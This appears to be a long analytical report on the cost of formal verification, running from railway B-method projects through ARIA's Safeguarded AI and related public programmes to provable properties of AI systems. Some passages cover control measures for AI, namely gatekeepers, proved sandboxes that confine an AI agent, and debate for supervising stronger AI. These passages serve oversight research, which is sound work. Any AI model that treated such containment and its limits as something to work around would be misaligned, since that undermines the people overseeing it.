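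If the 27% and Abrial's 4.6 person-months were both right and covered the same work, the whole Roissy development would have taken only 17 person-months, which looks very low for 183,000 lines of B. The most likely explanation is that Abrial's calculated figure covers only successful interactive proofs and leaves out the time engineers spend working out why an obligation fails, correcting the model and trying again.

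For Canarsie, Mentré reports that four people spent seven months turning the requirements into a formal model. Refinement to Ada, interactive proof and functional testing then each took three people three months. The total was 55 person-months, or about 4.6 person-years. The formal model took about half of that, and interactive proof took 16%.

If interactive proof took the same share of the effort on Line 14, the whole B development would have taken about 43 person-months. The real figure was almost certainly higher, since Matra's engineers were new to working on this scale, wrote all their refinements by hand and used tools that were still improving.

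The 55 person-months for Canarsie work out at less than seven minutes for each line of Ada, compared with 13 hours for each verified line of SACEM. Part of this gap comes from how the two projects were counted. Automatically generated code tends to be wordier than handwritten code, and Canarsie's total leaves out management and, as far as Mentré's list shows, the separate safety team that Dollé describes, which checked the models against the specification. SACEM's engineers also had to invent much of their method as they went along. But counting alone can't explain a difference of more than a hundredfold. Better tools and experience must have greatly reduced the work this kind of proof takes between the 1980s and 2006.

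For the same reasons, the 7.1 person-months for Line 14 can't be compared with seL4's 11 person-years of kernel-specific proof. The seL4 figure includes specifications, invariants and the repair of failed proofs, most of which a B project would record as modelling. Canarsie's 4.6 person-years is a closer comparison, although a train controller is far easier to prove than a kernel.

Some of the most important work took place before anyone wrote a line of B. Lecomte attributes Line 14's success to the effort put into the whole system, and contrasts it with another project in which engineers reconstructed a train-protection system from its old wiring. They proved all of the new software, but the trains could not stop precisely at stations because the specification did not ensure that they would. Abrial describes a milder case at Roissy, where the team adapted its requirements from those of an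 existing shuttle at Chicago's O'Hare airport. The changes caused problems that the team noticed only while building the model.

### Was B as cheap as ordinary development?

Both the customer and the supplier have claimed that B cost no more than conventional development. In slides published by Atelier B (2001), RATP, the customer, said that software developed in B cost about the same as software developed and validated conventionally, with higher quality and safety. It added that Matra used B on all its projects, even for parts that were not safety-critical. Essamé and Dollé (2006), in *B in Large-Scale Projects*, went further, writing that B was cheaper over the whole process, from specification to validation and sometimes certification.

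Neither claim includes a comparison that outsiders could check. Essamé and Dollé worked for Siemens, which sold systems built with B, and RATP had backed the method with its own money and reputation. Craigen and colleagues were independent and judged that formal methods had not added to SACEM's overall cost, but they had no cost figures for the product. They relied instead on RATP's acceptance of the proof as part of certification.

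The costs might balance because B could remove about as much work as it adds. Matra did no unit tests on Line 14's proved software, because the proofs replaced them. On SACEM, testing individual modules had taken 20% of the validation effort, or about 12% of all the work on the project if validation was three-fifths of the whole. Interactive proof took 16% of the listed effort on Canarsie. These percentages come from very different projects, so the comparison is rough.

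RATP has since published a more specific figure for another method, which it has used since 2010 to check some suppliers' finished software itself. It runs an automatic prover on a model derived from the code. The first use costs about as much as conventional validation, mainly because engineers have to adapt the tools to the supplier's way of working. Later changes are much cheaper to check. Bonvoisin reports that replacing validation tests with proof cut the overall validation workload by roughly 25%. He also reports that every use of the method has revealed unsafe bugs that the supplier's validation had missed.

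Tool costs weaken the claims for B. RATP and its partners had paid for Atelier B separately, so Matra could leave most of that expense out of its own accounts. Siemens and Alstom spread their later investment over many lines, and Alstom's B-based control system now runs on more than 100. Both companies reuse existing models whenever they can. Staffing was not a great obstacle, since one of Siemens's B teams counted anyone with a year's experience as an expert.

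When RATP began renewing its older lines in the early 2000s, European procurement rules prevented it from insisting on B, so its tenders asked for B or a method with equivalent power of proof. Only Alstom and Siemens were using B at the time, and some competitors chose modelling methods that did not include proof. RATP responded by paying for tools again. It developed and bought a prover that could work on those competitors' software, and supplied it to Ansaldo and Thales.

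Lecomte and colleagues, whose company earns its income from B, have found that industry takes little interest in formal methods unless a standard or a customer requires them, or they make some process about ten times faster. *A History of Formal Methods in Railways* (ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues, 2026) reports that use of the original B-method has recently declined outside railways, and lists the expertise it requires and the cost of exhaustive proof among the main difficulties. If B were cheaper for everyone, more companies would probably have adopted it without being required to. The saving that Siemens described in 2006 is believable for a company with mature tools and a stock of proved models, but Matra had neither when it started work on Line 14.

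## What does ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme offer?

Much like RATP before Line 14, ARIA is paying for both new proof tools and some of the first projects that could use them. Its £59m for Safeguarded AI, spread over about three and a half years, is about 7% of ARIA's total funding, which TNW (2024) reported as £800m over five years. That is a fairly ordinary size for an ARIA programme, as they range from £10m to £100m, according to ARIA's *Funding*.

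The programme began as an attempt to prove that a powerful AI's actions were safe. ARIA has since cancelled an £18m machine-learning award and a second round of industrial applications. More than half of the budget now appears to fund general proof tools and security software.

### The gatekeeper plan

David Dalrymple, the software engineer who first directed the programme, wanted to change how companies give customers access to powerful AI. Under the original plan, a customer such as a grid operator would use a "gatekeeper" instead of a general-purpose chatbot that will attempt almost any task. The gatekeeper would accept an AI's plan or control system only if it came with a proof that it met an agreed specification. Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes that success in a few industries was meant to build a consensus that powerful AI should reach users only through such gatekeepers.

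The proof would cover the AI's control system and the world model together. Suppose an AI decides when a remote hospital orders fuel for its generator. In the world model, the stock rises by one unit each day with probability 0.6 and falls by one unit with probability 0.4. The specification requires that, starting from 20 units, the chance of ever running out is below 0.1%. Simulations could suggest that this is true, but they can't cover an unlimited number of days.

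A certificate can. Here it is the function V(x) = (2/3)^x, and a checker has to confirm only two facts:

- V is never negative, and V(0) = 1.
- For any x above 0, the average value of V tomorrow equals its value today: 0.6 × (2/3)^(x+1) + 0.4 × (2/3)^(x−1) = (2/3)^x.

If the count stops when the fuel runs out, the average value of V stays at V(20). V ends at 1 whenever the hospital runs out, so its average must be at least the probability of running out. That probability is therefore at most (2/3)^20, or about 0.03%.

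This world model has no limit on storage. A real tank fills up, after which the stock can only stay level or fall, so the second fact is no longer true. With a limited tank, the hospital will certainly run out given enough time. A checker would accept the certificate for the original model, but the hospital would be wrong to rely on it.

Finding a suitable V by hand is easy here but may be hopeless for a neural network that controls a power grid. Ammann proposes training a second neural network to act as the certificate. AI would search for V, and a small trusted program would check the result.

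ARIA divided the work into three tracks. The tooling track would create languages for writing models, specifications and proofs, and software for storing and checking them. The machine-learning track would adapt the best available AI to use those tools. In its early request for interest, ARIA sought a single organisation to develop this AI as a general-purpose system. The applications track would then try the system in fields such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

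The programme funded nine teams for the first phase of applications, two of them led from Oxford, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). The start-up HASH leads one of the programme's projects, on pharmaceutical supply chains. Ammann's overview of the programme reports that the team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built a library of mathematical models of its processes.

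### The change of course

ARIA (2025) planned to spend £1m helping up to five teams prepare bids for the machine-learning track, and then give one of them £18m. The winner would be a non-profit organisation with strict governance and security, and ARIA expected it to work from early 2026 until the end of the programme. Bids were due on 1 October 2025.

ARIA stopped the competition shortly before the bids closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that AI companies would soon develop many of the abilities the track was meant to create, and that he would probably have rejected all the bids. This is a good reason not to spend £18m, although ARIA had already paid teams to prepare for three and a half months.

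ARIA then dropped the second phase of applications, which would have covered cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment or processes. The gatekeeper plan had assumed that companies might withhold their most dangerous models from the public. A gatekeeper would then have offered a safer way to use them. ARIA says the rapid progress of AI proved this assumption wrong. Ammann adds that an international agreement to require gatekeepers had become less likely to be reached in time. The nine existing projects kept their funding, and ARIA considered extending a few.

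Dalrymple became a technical advisor, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before its launch, replaced him as director. In her May 2026 thesis, she moved the £18m to the tooling track and made cybersecurity the first application. Dalrymple had already suggested a verified firewall for critical infrastructure as a showcase. He cited HACMS, whose former leader, Kathleen Fisher, was about to become ARIA's chief executive.

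These reasons support the first cancellation better than the second. If AI is improving faster than ARIA expected, companies will probably want to use it in power grids and hospitals sooner, and the need for guarantees there will grow. The stronger argument for cybersecurity is the practical one that Dalrymple expected quicker feedback from information technology than from physical industries, and the environment is easier to describe. In the call for cybersecurity proposals, Ammann argues that attackers who can only send data to a computer have a limited number of ways in, which engineers could in principle describe completely.

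The argument doesn't cover phishing, badly configured systems, compromised suppliers or physical side channels, such as a chip's power use, which can reveal a secret key. What it does cover is still hard to model. ARIA acknowledges that manufacturers often describe a processor's instructions only in prose, over hundreds of pages, and that the ambiguities become apparent when two implementations behave differently.

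Ammann still hopes to reach energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve, and has left open whether to hold another applications call in 2027.

### The money by track

The table shows how ARIA divides the £59m, according to its thesis, overview and calls for proposals. A dash marks a sum missing from these documents.

| Work | Sum | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Tooling, original budget | – | Fully allocated by May 2026 |
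| Tooling, added from machine learning | £18m | Fully allocated by May 2026 |
| Machine learning, preparation of bids | up to £1m | Finished |
| Machine learning, main award | £18m | Cancelled, money moved to tooling |
| Applications, first phase | – | Nine teams |
| Applications, second phase | – | Cancelled |
| Cybersecurity | £20m | Eight projects, with the call still open in December 2026 |
| Whole programme | £59m | Ends in late 2027 |

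The £20m for cybersecurity probably comes out of the £59m. If so, subtracting it, the £18m transfer and the £1m for bids leaves about £20m for the original tooling budget, the nine applications teams and any running costs that ARIA charges to the programme. The tooling track could therefore have received between £18m and about £38m.

### What the tooling track is building

The track's first part is theory. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes the goal as a single dissertation-length document that defines languages for world models, specifications, neural-network controllers and certificates. ARIA chose 22 projects for this, many in category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures fit together. By August 2026, seven had closed and 15 were still active, according to a list from Ammann's programme.

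The languages have to cover far more than a kernel or a train controller needs. A description of a power grid has to include on-off switches, continuously varying voltages, random weather and perhaps a neural network that makes decisions. Engineers already have separate mathematical languages for most of these. Ammann wants a common language for combining them, and compares the most ambitious version to the relational model of 1970, which most business databases still use.

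The second part is software that many AI agents can use at once. Today's proof assistants store proofs as text files for people to edit. ARIA wants a shared database that would check the proof whenever an agent added a theorem, and reject the theorem if the proof failed. Agents could work on separate copies and merge their results later. If two agents changed the same model in incompatible ways, the database would identify which property the combined changes broke.

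ARIA also funds ways for people to inspect all this, for example by showing them the hidden assumptions and unusual cases in a specification. The last group of projects deals with social questions, such as who decides how much risk a specification should allow, and how a regulator can be sure that a proof refers to the system a company is selling.

At £100,000 to £250,000 per person-year, the transferred £18m alone would pay for 72 to 180 person-years of work. seL4's tools took nine person-years, and Atelier B took more than 100. The £18m is a large budget for a proof tool, but ARIA is attempting something much broader than Atelier B, which handles one method and mostly one kind of program.

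### The cybersecurity call

In May 2026 ARIA offered £20m for teams to build important security software and prove its main security properties, with AI doing much of the work. It planned to fund three to six "blue teams" to build the software, at about £2.5m to £3.5m each, and one independent red team to attack it, at £2m to £3m. A blue team would typically have two to four people and work for 10 to 15 months, finishing by the end of November 2027.

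The work runs in eight-week sprints. The blue team builds and verifies something for six weeks, the red team attacks it for one, and in the last week the blue team studies the results and agrees a new target with ARIA. The short cycle lets ARIA raise its demands as AI improves. The red team can watch the development throughout, but it has only one week for focused attacks, while attackers had six in each round of HACMS.

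One of ARIA's example targets is software that manages a company's private network. It approves new devices, issues their encryption keys and tells each device which others it may contact. The proof would take for granted WireGuard, the program that encrypts the connections. Let D be the set of approved devices, P the set of pairs that company policy allows to connect, and C(d) the set of devices listed in the configuration of device d. The central invariant would then look roughly like this:

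- For every d in D and every e in C(d), e is also in D, and the pair (d, e) is in P.

Suppose a thief steals laptop x and the company removes it from D. The invariant holds only if the software also deletes x from every C(d). But a device that's switched off can't receive its new configuration, so its copy still lists x. The team has to decide whether C(d) means the configuration the software last issued or the one the device currently holds. The invariant is easier to prove for issued configurations, but ARIA's description of the threat includes attackers who exploit out-of-date configurations, and a proof about issued configurations alone would not rule out those attacks.

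Another example is SSH, the standard system for logging in to a server remotely. A first version would verify the code that handles incoming data and checks a user's identity, and a more ambitious one would replace the whole server program. ARIA prefers targets that can grow this way, because an early result is useful even if the team never finishes the larger one.

Teams must publish their specifications and proofs so that outsiders can check what they have proved. They keep ownership of the software, but if they have taken no steps towards using or selling it within 12 months of finishing, ARIA can transfer the commercial rights or require them to release it openly.

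ARIA estimates that a robust solution to cyber defence would be worth £1tn a year or more globally. ARIA takes the total cost of cybercrime to be several trillion pounds a year, and counts only the 30% to 40% that does not depend on phishing, compromised suppliers or similar methods. Achieving the full value would mean stopping all the attacks in that share worldwide. A few verified components would capture only a small part of it, and only if companies installed them.

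### The eight projects

ARIA has since funded eight cybersecurity projects, more than it had planned. Two of their aims are to contain AI agents and to protect code on millions of Android devices, according to the overview of Ammann's programme. The overview gives no sums for individual projects and does not make clear whether the red team is one of the eight.

The teams are difficult to fit into the original £20m at the advertised prices. Eight blue teams would cost £20m to £28m, excluding a red team. Seven blue teams and the red team would cost £19.5m to £27.5m. Either some awards are smaller than advertised or ARIA has found more money.

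It also intends to fund more teams. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gives 31 October 2026 as the deadline for a second round, with decisions due on 30 November. Ammann's funding page was still inviting applications in December. More teams would strain the red team, since ARIA described its job as working with three to five blue teams at a time.

The call gives team sizes and project lengths, so staff effort can be estimated without converting from money. Two people working for 10 months provide about 1.7 person-years, and four people working for 15 months provide five. If all eight projects are typical blue teams, they will provide between 13 and 40 person-years in total. The minimum rises to 20 if they all started on 1 September 2026, the date envisaged in the call, and run for the full 15 months.

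Even the largest typical team will therefore have fewer than the 8 person-years that the seL4 team estimated for building and proving a second, similar kernel, and ARIA is relying on AI to make up the difference.

That help costs money too. ARIA expects a team to budget up to £200,000 for computing in an average sprint. A 10-month project has time for five sprints, and a 15-month project for about seven once ARIA has added breaks for workshops and final reports. Computing could then cost £1m to £1.4m per team:

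| Length of project | Computing cost | Share of a £2.5m award | Share of a £3.5m award |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months, five sprints | £1m | 40% | 29% |
| 15 months, seven sprints | £1.4m | 56% | 40% |

These are upper estimates, because ARIA expects teams to need at most £200,000 on average. Even half that amount would be a large departure from seL4, whose published costs are almost entirely for people's time.

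### How many person-years is £59m?

The £59m budget would pay for about 240 to 590 person-years at £100,000 to £250,000 each, or roughly 70 to 170 people working full time for three and a half years. The main seL4 project had about five full-time people and took 22.7 person-years, so the budget would pay for about 10 to 26 projects of that size.

ARIA's call gives the effort for seL4 as about 27 person-years, a figure that probably counts the kernel's design and programming twice. Using that figure would reduce the range to between 9 and 22 projects.

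The cybersecurity call suggests that even this is too generous. A team in the middle of ARIA's ranges would have three people for 12 and a half months and an award of £3m. If it spent £1.2m on computing over six sprints, £1.8m would remain for 3.1 person-years of work. That is about £580,000 per person-year, more than twice the top of the assumed range. ARIA expects nearly all the money to go on staff and computing, so the teams may be paying salaries that compete with those at AI companies, employing extra specialists part-time, or both.

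At the general rate, the £20m for cybersecurity would fund 80 to 200 person-years, but the staff numbers in the call imply only 13 to 40, not counting the red team. Using the lower range for cybersecurity and the general rate for the other £39m gives about 170 to 430 person-years for the whole programme, or 7 to 19 seL4 projects.

This lower estimate counts only the person-years the programme can fund, and the computing budget is meant to replace some of that human work. If AI can write most of a proof, three people with £1.2m of computing might achieve more than a much larger team without it.

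### Work on AI and work on ordinary software

Only part of the programme concerns the behaviour of AI systems. Judging by their titles, four of the 22 theory projects deal directly with AI agents, machine learning or neural networks. Oxford's SAINT project, on certifying AI agents in the world, and a project on logic for verified machine learning were still active in August 2026. The other two, on the theory of safe learning and on verifying neural networks, had closed. Several other projects have titles that refer to safe AI but are about general modelling languages, which would be equally useful for a railway or a chemical plant.

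The nine original applications projects come closest to the gatekeeper plan because they were meant to provide numerical safety guarantees for AI systems in real industries. The cancelled second phase would have extended that work.

Most of ARIA's suggested cybersecurity targets are ordinary software, such as operating systems, browsers, encryption libraries and proof checkers. The main exception is the software that runs AI models for their users. ARIA wants proofs that this software keeps prompts and outputs confidential, prevents one customer's data from reaching another, and protects a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) from theft or tampering. These proofs would cover the software around a model, so the model itself could still give dangerous advice.

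Containing an AI agent is a similar problem. Suppose an agent runs inside a program that lets it read one folder and send messages to one server. Engineers could prove that the program blocks every other request. The proof would not depend on how the agent's neural network works, so it would remain valid if a more capable model replaced it. But it would not show whether the agent's messages to the permitted server are harmless.

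Ammann's thesis treats neural networks as mainly a practical difficulty. The planned languages can already describe a neural network, because it is a continuous function, but storing one and reasoning about it efficiently requires tools that use its structure. Roughly £20m of the funding was outside both the cybersecurity call and the transferred £18m. The projects that address AI behaviour most directly had to share that £20m with the rest of the original programme. It would pay for 80 to 200 person-years at the general rate, and these projects probably received well under half of it.

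## What do other public programmes offer?

Safeguarded AI has the largest published budget of the British and American programmes that aim at proofs or guarantees about AI, though its lead is small. Scaling Trust, also run by ARIA, has £49.8m, and the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has awarded £27m, but both also fund much work other than proof. DARPA, which funded HACMS, has at least four relevant programmes but does not include their total budgets in its descriptions.

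Some of these programmes try to guarantee how a machine-learning system will behave. Others help engineers prove properties of ordinary software or communication protocols. The Alignment Project funds AI safety in general, including some theory.

### Guarantees about how AI behaves

DARPA (2017) launched Assured Autonomy for driverless vehicles and drones that use machine learning. Existing approaches assumed that a system stops learning once it is in use. DARPA instead wanted "continual assurance", in which engineers make a provisional safety case when they design the system and keep updating it while the system operates. The programme was still running in May 2022, according to *Assured Autonomy* (2022), a note from DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office.

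The US National Science Foundation (NSF) runs Safe Learning-Enabled Systems with two philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. NSF planned to spend $20m over the 2023 and 2024 financial years and later announced 11 projects worth $10.9m (about £8.2m at $1.33 to the pound). Anyone who claims that a system meets a safety specification must back the claim with rigorous analysis, using experiments, mathematical proof or both.

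Six of the 11 project summaries mention guarantees, verification or theoretical assurances. The others describe work such as stress-testing self-driving cars or detecting unfamiliar data. The announcement gives no sums for individual projects, but if the funding were split equally, those six would receive about £4.5m.

These guarantees are often weaker than the proof of seL4. One project, at the University of Pennsylvania, uses conformal methods, which turn past errors into a limit on future ones. Suppose a robot has estimated its distance from an obstacle 99 times, and its worst error was 30cm. If the next estimate is made under the same conditions, each of the 100 errors is equally likely to be the largest, so the chance that the next one exceeds 30cm is at most 1%. This calculation doesn't require understanding the robot's neural network. But if fog comes down, the conditions change and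 the guarantee no longer applies.

Another project, led from the University of Illinois, builds on a design called Simplex. A neural network drives the vehicle until it nears the edge of a region that engineers have shown to be safe, and a simpler controller then takes over. The engineers can focus their proof on the simpler controller and the switch between the two, which is far easier than proving anything about the neural network.

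DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Quantified programme (AIQ) is more ambitious. It covers generative AI, including large language models. DARPA's *AIQ* sets out the hypothesis that mathematics and better measurement can guarantee what a system is capable of and when it will fail. A model that answers a question correctly may get a reworded version wrong, so DARPA wants guarantees that extend beyond the questions in a test.

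SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025) reports that the research institute SRI International won an AIQ contract on 15 May 2025. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) reports that Kitware, a software company, received $3.7m to lead the programme's testing and evaluation. That contract, at least, will pay for much work other than proof. A year into the programme, Shafto wrote in *Combining theory and benchmarks*, an abstract for a talk on AIQ, that there was still "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment".

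DARPA (2026) has since started CLARA, which combines machine learning with automated reasoning, software that draws conclusions by following logical rules. In a medical system, for example, a neural network might read a scan while the reasoning software checks that the recommended drug is safe for the patient. DARPA asks for "high assurance" and strong verifiability, which allows evidence other than formal proof.

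Some programmes on reliable AI fall outside this comparison. For example, the DARPA-NSF programme AI Forge is about interpretability, control and resistance to attack, according to SamSearch's *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Program to Enhance National Security*.

### Proofs about software and protocols

The closest American counterpart to ARIA's cybersecurity call is PROVERS, which DARPA (2023) announced as a way to make proof practical for ordinary programmers. An earlier DARPA project had shown that AI could help write and maintain large proofs. PROVERS lasts 42 months, the same as Safeguarded AI. DARPA's *PROVERS* lists a red team and a separate research centre to measure the results.

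One of its main aims is to reduce the work of repairing proofs when software changes, which was a large expense for seL4. BAE Systems received $6m (about £4.5m) to develop a framework for secure software (BAE Systems, 2024). Carnegie Mellon University's *Enabling Developers to Write Provably Correct Software* describes a team at the university that is working on tools that would let non-experts prove their code correct.

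Scaling Trust is about AI agents that deal with one another on behalf of people who may not trust each other. Suppose one agent is buying a used piano and another is selling it. The buyer doesn't want to reveal the most she would pay, and the seller doesn't want to reveal the least he would accept. ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026) divides the work of designing a protocol for such a case into several steps:

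- An agent turns its user's wishes into a precise security policy.
- The agents negotiate a policy they can both accept.
- Software describes an ideal protocol that assumes a trusted third party. Here, the third party would hear both prices and announce only "deal" or "no deal".
- Software then designs a cryptographic protocol that needs no third party, with a proof that it is secure, and writes the code.

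For the piano sale, the proof would have to show that neither agent can learn more from the real protocol than from the ideal one. The specification could still be wrong, even if the proof holds for every run. If the seller's agent can run the protocol repeatedly with different prices, it can halve the range of possible limits each time. If the buyer's limit is £1,000 or less, the agent would need at most ten runs to find it to the nearest pound.

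ARIA has not published how it splits the £49.8m between tracks. The first call offered £2m to £3m each for three research centres in the theory track, and £100,000 to £300,000 each for another 4 to 12 teams. That adds up to between £6.4m and £12.6m, or 13% to 25% of the programme's budget. Some of the tools may also involve proof. An initial £8m is for prizes in a competition between agents.

The theory track has started slowly. ARIA lists seven tooling projects but only two theory teams, which are studying questions such as whether AI models can learn to produce a checkable proof with each answer. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* still invites proposals for the three centres. If both theory teams hold the smaller type of award, ARIA has committed no more than £600,000 to the track so far.

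Some of the theory is also at a very early stage. In its call, ARIA compares AI security to information security before modern cryptography, because researchers still lack basic definitions of concepts such as alignment. They will have to agree on those definitions before anyone can prove that a system satisfies them.

### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project began in July 2025 with just over £15m for research on making AI systems do what people intend. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that new partners raised the total to £27m and the project made 60 awards from more than 800 applications. OpenAI contributed £5.6m of that total, and Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and several charities are also partners. The public contribution is therefore less than £21.4m.

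The awards cover subjects from economics to cognitive science. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes one research area that has formal guarantees as an explicit aim, but the institute has not published that area's share of the money.

Much of this area concerns debate, a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In one version, an AI called the prover breaks a difficult claim into smaller ones, and a second AI, the estimator, judges how likely each is to be true. A person needs to check only a small part of the argument. Researchers have proved that, if both AIs play their best strategies, the prover's claims are correct most of the time.

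That theorem relies on strong assumptions. The argument must be stable, which roughly means that small errors in judging the smaller claims don't change the conclusion, and UK AISI expects most real arguments to have at least one unstable step. The proof that a suitable estimator exists also uses an exponential-time algorithm, which would be impractical for large problems. The institute is paying researchers to weaken these assumptions. Even if they succeed, their proof will only cover an idealised training method, and somebody will still have to show that a real AI trained this way behaves as the theorem predicts.

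UK AISI originally said a second round would open in summer 2026. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

### How the programmes compare

The table converts each published total to person-years at £100,000 to £250,000 each. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Programme | Total | Length | Awards | Typical award | Person-years |
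|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded AI | £59m | Mid-2024 to late 2027 | At least 39 | £2.5m–£3.5m (cybersecurity) | 240–590 |
| Scaling Trust | £49.8m | From 2026, projects of up to 18 months | 9 so far | £0.1m–£3m | 200–500 |
| Alignment Project | £27m | From 2025, no fixed project length | 60 | £0.45m (average) | 110–270 |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | £8.2m | Projects of up to 4 years | 11 | £0.7m (average) | 33–82 |
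| PROVERS | – | 42 months | – | £4.5m (one contract) | – |
| AIQ | – | From 2025 | – | £2.8m (one contract) | – |
| CLARA | – | From 2026 | – | – | – |
| Assured Autonomy | – | From 2017 | – | – | – |

Safeguarded AI's budget is only 18% larger than Scaling Trust's, but it is unusual in how much of the money is for proof. If a third of the Alignment Project's £27m goes to work on formal guarantees, which may be an overestimate, then adding Scaling Trust's planned theory track and six-elevenths of the NSF awards gives £20m to £26m for all three programmes. That is less than half of Safeguarded AI's £59m.

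Safeguarded AI's awards are not unusually large. The PROVERS contract with BAE Systems is worth more than any of ARIA's advertised cybersecurity awards. ARIA's theory awards are much smaller. The University of Oxford lists three, worth £682,000, £234,000 and £85,000.

Most of the awards are too small for one team to finish a proof like seL4's. The whole seL4 project took 22.7 person-years. The Alignment Project's usual maximum of £1m pays for 4 to 10 person-years, and its average award pays for 2 to 4.5. NSF's largest awards, $1.5m over four years, pay for about 4.5 to 11. The seL4 team estimated that a second, similar kernel would take 8 person-years. The maximum awards from either programme might cover that, but only if staff were cheap and the tools already existed.

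A Scaling Trust research centre would have enough money for 8 to 30 person-years, but would have to spend it within 18 months. The BAE Systems contract looks large enough, at 18 to 45 person-years, but a defence contractor may well charge more than a university. At the £580,000 per person-year that ARIA's cybersecurity call implies, $6m would buy fewer than eight person-years.

These comparisons are a little unfair to the smaller awards, because few of their holders are trying to verify a complete system. A mathematician can prove an important theorem about debate in a year or two. Small awards suit that kind of work, but another funder will have to pay to turn the theorem into a proof about a working system.

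The four published totals add up to about £144m, or roughly 580 to 1,440 person-years. This includes company and charity money and a lot of research on subjects other than proof, but it leaves out whole programmes. The White House has requested $5.039bn for DARPA in the 2027 financial year, and 1% of that would be about £38m, more than the Alignment Project's total. NSF also funds individual projects on verifying neural networks outside its named programme. France, Germany and the EU support research on trustworthy AI too, and any of it that aims at proof would add to the total. Public spending on proof could therefore be well above or below £144m.

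Private companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, so £144m spread over several years is less than a thousandth of what they spend in one. Most of the private money pays for data centres and chips, and the cost of a proof depends on what has to be proved, not on how much the system cost to train, so the comparison doesn't show that proof is underfunded. It also doesn't show how much AI companies spend on verifying their own software. Some of their spending makes public research cheaper, since ARIA is counting on commercial models to write many of its proofs.

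## Which properties of AI could be proved, and what would each need?

The easiest properties to prove are those that engineers already know how to specify. They can specify the ordinary software around an AI almost completely. They can specify how a trained network should respond near a particular input, but usually not how it should respond in general. If the network controls a machine, they also need a model of the machine and its surroundings. They lack most of the specification needed to prove that a general-purpose AI will not cause serious harm.

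### Ordinary software around an AI

This software includes servers that run AI models, network barriers that control what leaves a data centre, and sandboxes, which are programs that limit what an AI agent can do. If P is the set of permitted actions, the main property of a sandbox is:

- For every sequence of requests r₁, …, rₙ, if the sandbox carries out request rᵢ, then rᵢ is in P.

Engineers can prove this with the methods of seL4 or Line 14. A server that several customers share also needs a confidentiality property:

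- In any two runs where customer B sends the same prompts, B receives the same outputs, whatever the other customers send.

Suppose the server handles requests in batches, so that customer B waits longer when customer A is busy. If response times count as outputs, the property is false, and making it true would require slowing the server down. If they don't count, the server can meet the specification and still let B learn how busy A is.

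*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) suggests several targets of this kind. One is to have AI translate programs from C into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors, and prove that the new program behaves like the old one and lacks certain security flaws. Those two requirements conflict if the C program has such a flaw, so somebody has to decide which behaviour to keep. Another is to replace old software altogether, with AI working out from the code what it was meant to do. The AI could mistake a bug for intended behaviour and write it into the specification.

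Proofs already cover ordinary programs as large as the Roissy shuttle's 158,000 lines of Ada. For a model server, the main gap is likely to be the hardware, because the proof would have to either describe the graphics chips that run the model or assume they work correctly.

### A trained network's answers

Engineers train a network precisely when they can't write down the rule they want it to follow. But they can still require that small changes to an input leave the answer the same. Suppose a network f gives every possible label a score and correctly labels the photograph x₀ "cat". Its robustness within ε is the property:

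- For every image x whose pixels all differ from those of x₀ by at most ε, f_cat(x) > f_k(x) for every other label k.

There are too many such images to test, so verification tools calculate a range for each neuron's output instead. Most neurons in these networks output max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of their inputs. For example, a small network might have an input x between −1 and 1, two neurons that output a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x), and a final output y = a + b. The aim is to prove y ≤ 1.5.

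Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, which shows only that y ≤ 2, so the tool splits the problem into two cases. If x ≥ 0, b is 0 and y is at most 1. If x ≤ 0, a is 0 and y is again at most 1. These cases cover every x, so the proof is complete. A network with n such neurons could need up to 2ⁿ cases, but the best tools avoid most of them by calculating tighter ranges.

An annual competition measures how well this works. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) compared 13 tools on 24 main benchmarks, up from 16 benchmarks in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025). The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 properties in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The table shows its results on some of the benchmarks.

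| Network | Parameters | Proved | Disproved | Unresolved | Average time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 image classifier | 138m | 18 | 0 | 0 | 20 minutes |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6m | 139 | 38 | 23 | 100 seconds |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9m–1.8m | 0 | 36 | 9 | 8 minutes |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 | 100 seconds |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 | 2 minutes |
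| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 | 20 seconds |

VGG16 was the largest network in the competition. Some of the properties to be proved for it let a single pixel vary, and others let all 150,528 input values vary at once. The winner proved all 18 properties on one rented computer with a single graphics card, within a total limit of six hours.

The vision transformers are about 1,800 times smaller than VGG16, but α,β-CROWN left 77 of their 200 properties unresolved, partly because the benchmark's designers had removed the easy cases. Large language models are also transformers, and one with 100 billion parameters would be more than 700 times the size of VGG16 and more than a million times the size of these vision transformers.

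Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200 transformer properties. It may be right, but the benchmark contains almost no false properties that could expose a faulty tool. The organisers also penalised ACT for ten answers on other benchmarks. Even α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Results from these tools therefore deserve less trust than a proof in Isabelle. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

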